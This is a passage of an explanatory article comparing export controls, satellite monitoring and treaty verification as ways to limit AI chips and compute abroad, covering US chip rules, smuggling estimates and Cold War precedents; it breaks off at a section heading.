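# Technology denial and cooperative verification in arms control and AI

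## Three ways to limit or watch another state's technology

Governments limit dangerous technology abroad mainly through export controls and arms control. Under export controls, the states that make the technology refuse to sell it to states they distrust. Under arms control, rival states accept a limit and let each other check compliance. Governments also watch one another from outside, without permission, using satellites and other intelligence tools. These practices were developed for nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, and they now extend to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and researchers have begun to work out how states could verify each other's compliance with a future AI agreement.

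If a state runs 100,000 AI chips at one site, another government could learn this from paperwork, satellites, or the state itself.

A technology denial regime is a set of export controls by which suppliers withhold goods or know-how from a state that has not agreed to go without them. Chip exports to such a state generate paperwork because the makers are abroad and need their own government's permission to export. A licence application names the buyer and the destination, so officials in the exporting country can add up what they have approved and compare the total with the makers' sales records. They keep these records to decide who may have the chips at all. Buyers in the denied state may try to evade the controls by diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or place that its licence does not allow, which makes the records hard to interpret. The Decoder recounted that in 2025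 Bloomberg's reporters found 39 planned data centres in western China that expected to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with about 70 percent of the planned capacity in one complex. The reporters worked from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, none of which explained how the developers would get the chips. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, US officials doubted that China could secure so many.

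Satellite images give a rougher count of a site's chips. Large numbers of chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outside the building, where analysts can count it from orbit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, identifies cooling units and their fans in satellite images and uses the counts to model the power available to the computers, according to its *Methodology*. In September 2026 its *Google Omaha* put one site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. For that estimate Epoch could also consult regulatory filings, which a secretive state would not publish. Epoch's researchers caution that fan speed can change an estimate up to twofold, TechSpot reported, so an estimate of 100,000 chips could be far off. Intelligence services can compare the images with other sources. Arms control specialists call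 a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools its national technical means (NTM). Using them to observe another state without its permission is called unilateral monitoring.

Finally, the state might report the 100,000 chips itself because it has signed an agreement that requires it to. Inspectors then test this declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology way to do so: international inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that none leaves. This is cooperative verification, the checking of an accepted limit by methods that the inspected party has agreed to. It should count declared chips far more exactly than a satellite can, but it does not count undeclared compute, the AI chips or data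 centres that a party has not reported.

### Chips, data centres, training runs and compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, and researchers began using them for AI in earnest around 2010 to 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre processors, which excludes phone chips. Chip models differ widely in speed, so Epoch converts its counts into H100-equivalents.

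A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools the chips. The chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. At that density, 100,000 chips would fill roughly 1,400 racks and draw about 140 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is a normal size for the industry. The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's directory average about 160 megawatts of power for computing, and the largest exceed 1,000.

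In a training run, a model learns from large amounts of data. This is the most computationally demanding part of AI development. Once training ends, the developer deploys the model, running many copies to answer users' requests. Training and deployment can use the same chips, and each can occupy tens of thousands of them, so an observer cannot tell which is happening by counting chips.

Compute is short for computing power, and the word has two senses. It can mean capacity, in operations per second, or the total number of operations that went into a particular model. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

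total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of peak speed achieved

An inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can calculate the largest training run the site could have completed in, say, three months. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations as the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024. This figure dates quickly. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train leading models had roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade.

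Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it is the easiest to govern. Large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a published algorithm can easily copy it, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are quantifiable because people can count them and measure their speed. Very few firms can make them. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data and algorithms "low" on detectability and no better than "medium" on the other three.

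These ratings are judgements, and there are good reasons to discount the detectability rating. A builder can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. An observer who finds it still cannot tell which models it runs, or whether it is doing AI work at all. Scher and Thiergart would rather trace chips along the supply chain than search for secret data centres, and they add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

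The four properties also favour different measures. Denial depends on excludability and a small number of suppliers, satellite monitoring on detectability, and declarations on having something to count. According to the UN brief, excludability makes compute "contested" because some countries already enforce export controls on the hardware. A state that has lost access to chips through these controls has reason to distrust a proposal to count the ones it still has.

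### Four questions that sort any measure

Export licensing withholds a capability, while a treaty inspection confirms that a party has kept to a limit it accepted. This difference in purpose affects how much the monitoring side needs to know. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress in 2011, notes that treaty verification may need more specific information than intelligence agencies want for their own purposes, although the agencies also collect data on weapons characteristics that no treaty limits. An inspectorate checking a ceiling of 100,000 chips needs a reliable count. Export officials also want to know who bought the chips, through which intermediaries, and what they will be used for.

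The three methods differ in their legal basis. Denial rests on the supplier's domestic law, which governs the seller directly and reaches the buyer through the terms of the licence, without the buyer's government signing anything. Observation from orbit requires no legal act by the observed state. A treaty binds the inspected state because that state joined it. Obligations imposed by the UN Security Council do not fit neatly into any of these categories. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), written by a panel of government experts, counts them as a proper object of verification alongside treaties. The Council created two commissions to investigate and eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their inspectors did much of what treaty inspectors do, but Iraq had to admit them because of the Council's decisions, not because of an arms control treaty it had negotiated.

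The three approaches differ in who collects the information and who sees it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names three possible checkers: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses; the exporting company; and independent auditors, for whom no accreditation system yet exists. All three would be helping to enforce US law, which gives the state where the chips are located no claim to the findings. Intelligence agencies share even less because they fear exposing their sources and methods. Edward Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, concludes that complete sharing with international bodies "cannot and should not ever happen."

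Agreed regimes also keep some information secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes data on nuclear reactors, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons lets a state keep secret that it has declared chemical weapons. The parties decide in advance what will be disclosed, though, and the inspected state has a say.

Refusing to be monitored is most serious under an agreement. A buyer that refuses an exporter's check risks losing its supply, but its government has broken no promise. A state cannot refuse satellite observation and can only try to hide. Under an agreement, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could presume a substantive violation from a refusal to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The United Nations panel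 warned that even reluctant participation may arouse suspicion. The other parties can then raise the matter through diplomatic channels, adjust their own forces, or in the extreme case leave the treaty.

| | Technology denial | Unilateral monitoring | Cooperative verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Withholding a capability | Gathering information for the watching state's own use | Confirming an accepted limit |
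| Which legal act binds the monitored party? | The supplier's export law and licence terms | None | An agreement that the party has joined |
| Who collects the information, and who sees it? | Exporters and the supplier's government, which keeps it | Intelligence agencies, which share it selectively | The parties or an international body, under agreed rules |
| What follows a refusal? | Loss of supply | No request to refuse; the party can only hide | Suspicion or a finding of violation, then dispute |

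### Why unilateral monitoring stands apart

Satellites belong in a third category, separate from cooperative verification and denial. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States and Russia would operate their satellites with or without a treaty, while on-site inspections exist only under one. Satellites also differ from denial because photographing a site does not withhold technology from anyone. Pictures of the 100,000-chip site could lead one government to tighten its licensing and another to ask for an inspection under an agreement. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. They say it has precedent and is feasible for a single state, but that third parties would find the results harder to check.

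The classification by Wasil and colleagues is the closest to the one used here, but it sorts methods by how much cooperation they need. It separates methods that a state can use alone, those that need access to the suspected state, and those that need rules about hardware. Wasil and colleagues therefore list both satellite imagery and customs data under national technical means. They cite Blue Lantern, the US State Department's programme of checks on exported defence goods, as a precedent for using customs data.

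That is a useful way to ask what is feasible without an agreement, but it obscures a difference of purpose. Blue Lantern enforces the exporter's conditions on its own sales, and the exporter has leverage because it can stop selling to the customer. A government observing foreign territory by satellite has no such leverage over what it sees.

### Two meanings of "verification"

Writers on both sides of this divide use the word "verification". Avellar defines it as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. She divides it into checks on where the chips are, who has them and what they are doing. Another IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also uses the word for checking on chips after their sale, to deter and catch smugglers. In both reports, one government has made the rule, and the people being checked are exporters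 and their customers.

In arms control, by contrast, verification is the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. US law uses the word in the same way. The U.S. Code section *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress so that arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament agreements can be verified. Ifft defines verification more narrowly, as the political judgement about whether a party has complied. He calls the gathering of data "monitoring", which would cover satellite images and inspectors' counts, though he admits that popular usage does not separate the two terms.

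Some definitions of verification are broad enough to cover both senses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes verification in general as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, which fits a customs officer as well as a treaty inspector. The United Nations panel treated better tracking of exports as a way to help monitor states' obligations, but it meant the obligations of exporting states. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to maintain export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Council checks whether the supplier is withholding what it should.

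A claim that someone has "verified" the 100,000 chips therefore leaves open whether their owner consented to a limit or a check. The ambiguity matters because the methods overlap, and Avellar herself expects that export-control mechanisms could later monitor compliance with AI agreements. One such mechanism estimates a chip's location by timing signals between it and servers at known locations. If the United States requires this system as a condition of export, the results help it catch diversion, and a buyer who switches the system off may get no more chips. If two states write the same system into a treaty, each can demand results about the other's chips, and a state that switches it off violates the treaty.

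## How export denial works, from Cold War lists to AI chips

Export controls follow much the same steps whether the goods are machine tools, centrifuge parts or AI chips. A government publishes a list of controlled items. A company that wants to export one applies for a licence, and officials refuse it or approve it with conditions. Officials may later visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, and they can punish anyone who breaks the rules. The exporting government learns something at almost every step, mostly from the seller, while the buyer's government may learn nothing.

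### From the control list to the penalty

A control list describes goods by their technical properties, so a maker cannot escape it by renaming a product. For AI chips the main property is total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition, so it counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Regulators count in trillions, which gives:

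TPP of one H100 = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

When the exporting government publishes the list, chip designers learn exactly how fast a chip can be before it needs a licence.

The United States also lists companies. When BIS, the US export control agency, puts a foreign company on its Entity List, sellers need a licence to supply it with US technology, even if the goods would otherwise need none. BIS can still grant these licences. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, the committee's then chairman complained that BIS had approved more than $23 billion worth of licences for such companies in China.

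Officials learn most from the licence application, in which the exporter names the buyer, the item, the quantity and the intended use. For Nvidia's H200, a chip that the United States opened to licensing for China in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the exporter to report how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. The buyer has to give the seller much of this information first, so a Chinese cloud company that wants H200s has to tell an American chipmaker who its customers are. Outsiders normally see none of it, because US law keeps licence applications confidential.

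Before a batch of H200s ships, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as the application stated. After delivery, the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. BIS can read the laboratory's results, but to find out whether the buyer is complying, it needs the buyer's records or a visit.

In an end-use check, officials of the exporting state visit to confirm that a controlled item is in the place and put to the use stated in the licence. They can match serial numbers to shipping documents and question staff. This is the only step at which the exporting government sees the goods itself, and only on the day of the visit.

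Penalties fall most heavily on people within reach of the exporting country's courts. A wilful violation of the US law can bring up to 20 years in prison. For a company abroad with no staff or money in the United States, the practical penalty is usually the loss of US supplies. Imposing either penalty takes investigators, and BIS has few. Legis1 reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, described its enforcement unit as overburdened at a congressional hearing in July 2026, where he was defending a request for another $215 million.

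### The supplier groups

Refusing to export a product achieves little if another country will sell the same thing. The United States and its allies first addressed this problem in 1949 by setting up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. Exceptions required every member's consent, so each could veto the others' sales of listed goods. COCOM was not based on a treaty and relied on each government to police its own companies. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994.

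Most of the other groups formed in response to specific alarming events. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran led to the creation in 1985 of the Australia Group, which covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment to make them. Seven Western industrial powers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in controlling conventional arms and dual-use goods in 1996, without naming an adversary.

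None of the four gives members a COCOM-style veto over each other's sales. Members agree on common lists and guidelines, and each government decides its own licences. In the nuclear, chemical and missile groups, a government that refuses a licence notifies the others, and a member considering essentially the same sale is expected to consult that government first. Members thus learn which buyers their partners distrust, though the buyer is told only that one application has failed.

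The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, decide by consensus. The United States imposed the 2022 AI chip controls on its own. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own national controls in 2023.

### Where the phrase "technology denial regime" comes from

Members of these groups call them export control regimes, while critics call them "technology denial regimes". It is unclear who coined the critics' term, but Indian officials and strategic writers probably did most to make it familiar. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested by the start of 1967, and nuclear suppliers treated India as a risk after its 1974 nuclear test. The refusals spread to other fields. In the late 1980s the United States declined to sell India the type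 of Cray supercomputer it wanted and offered a weaker model for weather forecasting. India responded by founding a state computing centre, C-DAC, which built parallel supercomputers. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and its Russian supplier over rocket-engine technology, and Russia ended up selling India the engines but not the know-how to make them.

Indian speakers called all of this "technology denial". When the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction in September 2008, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said the decision ended both the country's isolation from the nuclear mainstream and "the technology denial regime".

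Critics objected partly because suppliers had drafted the rules among themselves and applied them to states that had not agreed to them. They also suspected that security was a pretext for protecting a commercial lead. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, has made the same case in milder terms. In its summit documents, it objects to "undue restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes and calls for replacing suppliers' clubs with universal agreements that all states can help negotiate. India joined the missile group in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, so it seems to have objected at least partly to being left out.

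### Treaty promises of access

The critics' strongest argument comes from the text of the treaties. Article IV of the NPT affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) makes a similar promise and adds that parties must avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes further by barring parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and that impede peaceful trade in chemicals. It also requires them to review their trade regulations for consistency with the convention. A country that has renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspections can fairly ask why another party still refuses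 to sell it a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel.

The suppliers cite other articles of the same treaties, which forbid parties to help anyone acquire the weapons. They argue that licensing is how an exporter meets this obligation, and that a seller unable to refuse suspicious buyers would sell less to everybody. The text supports both readings. The treaties do not settle who decides whether a buyer is dangerous, and in practice the supplier decides. In 1992 the Australia Group's members undertook to review their chemical controls, aiming to remove them for CWC parties in full compliance, but the group still maintains its lists more than thirty years later.

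India could base an argument against export controls on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no treaty gives any country a similar claim to AI chips. When China challenged the US chip controls in December 2022, it had to use trade law, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization, whose rules contain an exception for essential security interests.

### Domestic law with a long reach

The supplier groups' guidelines are political commitments, and a member that ignores them breaks no international law. National statutes make the controls legally binding. The US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises BIS to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

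US export controls can apply to goods outside the United States. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers anything of US origin and anything that leaves the United States. It also covers foreign goods with more than 25 percent US content, generally, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations, and some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment, whatever their content. This last rule matters most for AI chips because most of them are made in Taiwan. A Malaysian firm that resells an Nvidia server to a Thai firm may need permission from the US government, even if neither the server nor the seller has ever been in the United States.

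Security Council resolution 1540 requires every state to maintain export controls, mainly to keep the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state buyers. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology. The resolution does not require states to adopt the supplier groups' lists or to refuse exports to any particular country, and it leaves rights under the NPT, BWC and CWC intact. It does not cover AI chips, so the US chip controls rest on US law.

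### Why a check needs the host's consent

A government can refuse an export licence on its own, but its officials cannot lawfully search a warehouse in another country without that country's permission. Denial therefore depends on foreign consent when goods need to be inspected abroad, and the case of China shows how important that consent can be.

In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters on how end-use visits would work. The US side sends its request to the ministry, which arranges and joins the visit. China accepted this procedure for checking American goods but did not accept any limit on its own technology.

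Visits have often been delayed. On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the chip controls, BIS announced deadlines for them. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which means extra paperwork and no licence exceptions. After another 60 days without a check, it begins moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day. China's ministry then allowed a series of visits, and in December BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the list. It moved nine Russian organisations, whose government had not cooperated, to the Entity List.

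The policy penalizes a company for its government's refusal to allow a visit, even though the company may have wanted the visit. It worked quickly in late 2022 because the Chinese companies needed American parts, but it gives BIS no leverage over a company that has stopped buying them.

### AI chips: from a flat refusal to a ration

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, the machines that make them and supercomputers. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes them as a sea change, partly because they restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers anywhere in the world, even with goods outside US jurisdiction. The rules initially covered a chip only if both its speed and the speed of its links to other chips were above set thresholds, so Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions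 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and lowered the speed threshold. It also extended licensing to more countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, because it had seen Chinese entities obtain restricted items through third countries.

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it kept the older controls on China.

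In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fall below both 21,000 TPP and a memory speed limit. The H200 (15,832 TPP) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) does not. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to US customers. BIS said it wanted to ensure that the destination's computing capability would not exceed that of the United States.

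A cap like this resembles a treaty ceiling, except that China had no part in setting it and the United States can change it by publishing a new rule.

The volumes became public in November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them under a law that lets the committee publish licence data if secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December and May, and BIS had approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868 across 21 applications, or 26 percent of the request. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of them. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military,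 but Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on it when BIS approved the licences.

An export licence does not show that a sale took place. By May roughly ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none to them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes their hesitation to guidance from Beijing, which is promoting domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

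Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and said in November that it had stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The two numbers are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another period, or the Hong Kong figure is too high, and US officials could not determine which from licence records alone.

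### Renting what one cannot buy

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them in another country and sending its data there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s as data centres there met this demand. In one reported case, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, Chinese engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia and trained models on American chips in data centres there. Since 2023 US rules had barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but they did not specify whether renting counted.

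BIS answered with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. The number of H100s that reaches the threshold is:

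12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

News reports rounded this to about 750. Faster chips reach it in smaller numbers, as National Law Review's calculations show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

Five racks, each drawing a little over 100 kilowatts, use between half a megawatt and one megawatt in total. Estimating a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment could not reveal this load in an ordinary data centre, or show whose work the racks were doing. The rule therefore relies on customer records, which are the only practical evidence.

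The seller must find out whom the data centre serves. BIS expects the seller to obtain the centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold applies across data centres that pool their computing through a network, so splitting the work among sites does not avoid it.

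The duty continues after the sale. According to National Law Review (2026), an operator needs permission for chips it already owns if its centre later starts renting out more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries, and centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. It also exempts data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips there without triggering this control.

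The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities. In the five countries, companies with American parents are exempt if the seller sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, quantities, TPP and destination.

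The least settled question is how the controls apply to past deployments. BIS now says that the 2023 wording always covered a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing, and it invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS had said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that limited such rentals, so companies that relied on that position have a reasonable grievance.

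### How many chips get through

The most careful public estimate of smuggling that covers a full year comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Better data would narrow the uncertainty about chip smuggling, but most of the evidence is indirect because nobody records a successful diversion. Advertisements for restricted chips may describe the same stock several times or stock that does not exist. Company accounts can also mislead. Singapore made up about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial report as of early February 2025, which looked suspicious until Nvidia explained that its filings show where it sends the bill, not where it ships the goods,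 as Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025) reported. Chips in a Malaysian data centre that serves Chinese customers are not smuggled, though a careless count could include them.

Criminal cases suggest a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. The US Commerce and Justice departments stated in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At roughly $30,000 a chip, each billion would buy about 33,000. These are still allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found. The methods are common in trade fraud, such as false declarations and intermediaries that hide the real buyer. The new limits on renting computing abroad could increase demand for smuggled chips, since Chinese companies that could rent had less reason to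 pay a smuggler's price.

### The Megaspeed investigation

In 2024 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, on suspicion that it was helping move restricted chips to China. That year a US official visiting a data centre in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, according to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026). The equipment could have been awaiting shipment elsewhere or delayed installation, and one visit was not enough to determine which.

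In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this timeline from the two departments' joint statement, which announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

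Critics ask why Commerce never put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted it listed for months and that the decision was Commerce's, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it. It is unclear whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. An Entity List entry would have bound every seller, not just Nvidia.

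Singapore, the host state, has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over commercial declarations. Its authorities found insufficient evidence to tie the former chief executive to suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), but their inquiry into the company and six other people continues. Two sources familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had given Singapore only limited help in tracing the servers. Singapore had admitted American agents and sent its police with them, but no agreement obliged the United States to help in return.

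Other hosts are collecting information under their own laws. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The remote-access rule gives such governments a motive to do so, because Commerce warned that it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

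### Trackers in the packaging

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US investigators had also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. Some trackers were in the packaging and some were inside the servers. The technique is decades old, and investigators had earlier used it on aircraft parts.

A tracker shows investigators the route a shipment takes, which no licence document can. Like a satellite, it works without the consent of the countries along the way, although its purpose is export enforcement. Secrecy and the need to choose which shipments to follow limit its use. Congress has been considering an open and general alternative, the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents as a measure against smuggling.

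### The four questions applied to chip controls

The US rules still aim to withhold a capability despite the H200 licences, since they block the newest chips and ration the older ones. They rest entirely on US law. China has signed no agreement to them, and Malaysia and Singapore have consented only to particular visits and to whatever their own laws require.

Information passes only one way, from the data centre's customers to the data centre, then to the seller and, on request, to BIS. The Chinese government has no right to see what its own companies disclosed, and its best source on the licences so far has been an American congressional committee in dispute with the Commerce Department.

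A buyer that refuses to answer questions about its goods loses its supply. Under the new rule, a data centre's failure to answer counts against the seller, much as refusing an inspector counts against a party to a treaty, but the data centre has no international body to appeal to. The threat of losing supply weakens as the buyer needs the goods less. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying H200s that Washington had approved, and a company that no longer wants American chips has no reason to answer US questions about the ones it already has.

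## Monitoring without permission: satellites, sensors and intelligence

When a company stops needing American chips, US officials lose the paperwork showing what it owns and must monitor it from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other this way for most of the Cold War. Neither would admit the other's inspectors, so each counted the other's missiles with its own national technical means.

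Satellite cameras photographed silos, shipyards and airfields. Infrared sensors in high orbits detected the heat of missile launches. Listening posts, ships and aircraft recorded telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight, which analysts used to work out the missile's weight and how many warheads it could release. Seismometers registered underground nuclear tests. All of these sensors work from orbit, from international waters or airspace, or from the territory of the watching state and its allies.

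By the mid-1980s satellite cameras could make out objects four inches across and identify objects four feet across, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Cloud and long northern nights still blocked their view. Analysts could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one in the pictures, and counting the interceptors stored in a factory required a visit.

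### Why the pictures stay secret

The state under observation does not learn which of its sites the other side photographed, how sharp the pictures were or what the analysts concluded. If it did, it could move work indoors or schedule it between satellite passes. The United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until President Carter mentioned them in a speech in October 1978, six years after it signed treaties that relied on them. In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave *Jane's Defence Weekly* satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction, and an American court convicted him under the espionage laws.

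This secrecy becomes a handicap when a government wants to accuse a rival. It can ask other countries to trust the accusation, or it can publish the evidence and show the rival how good its sensors are.

### How two treaties protected the satellites

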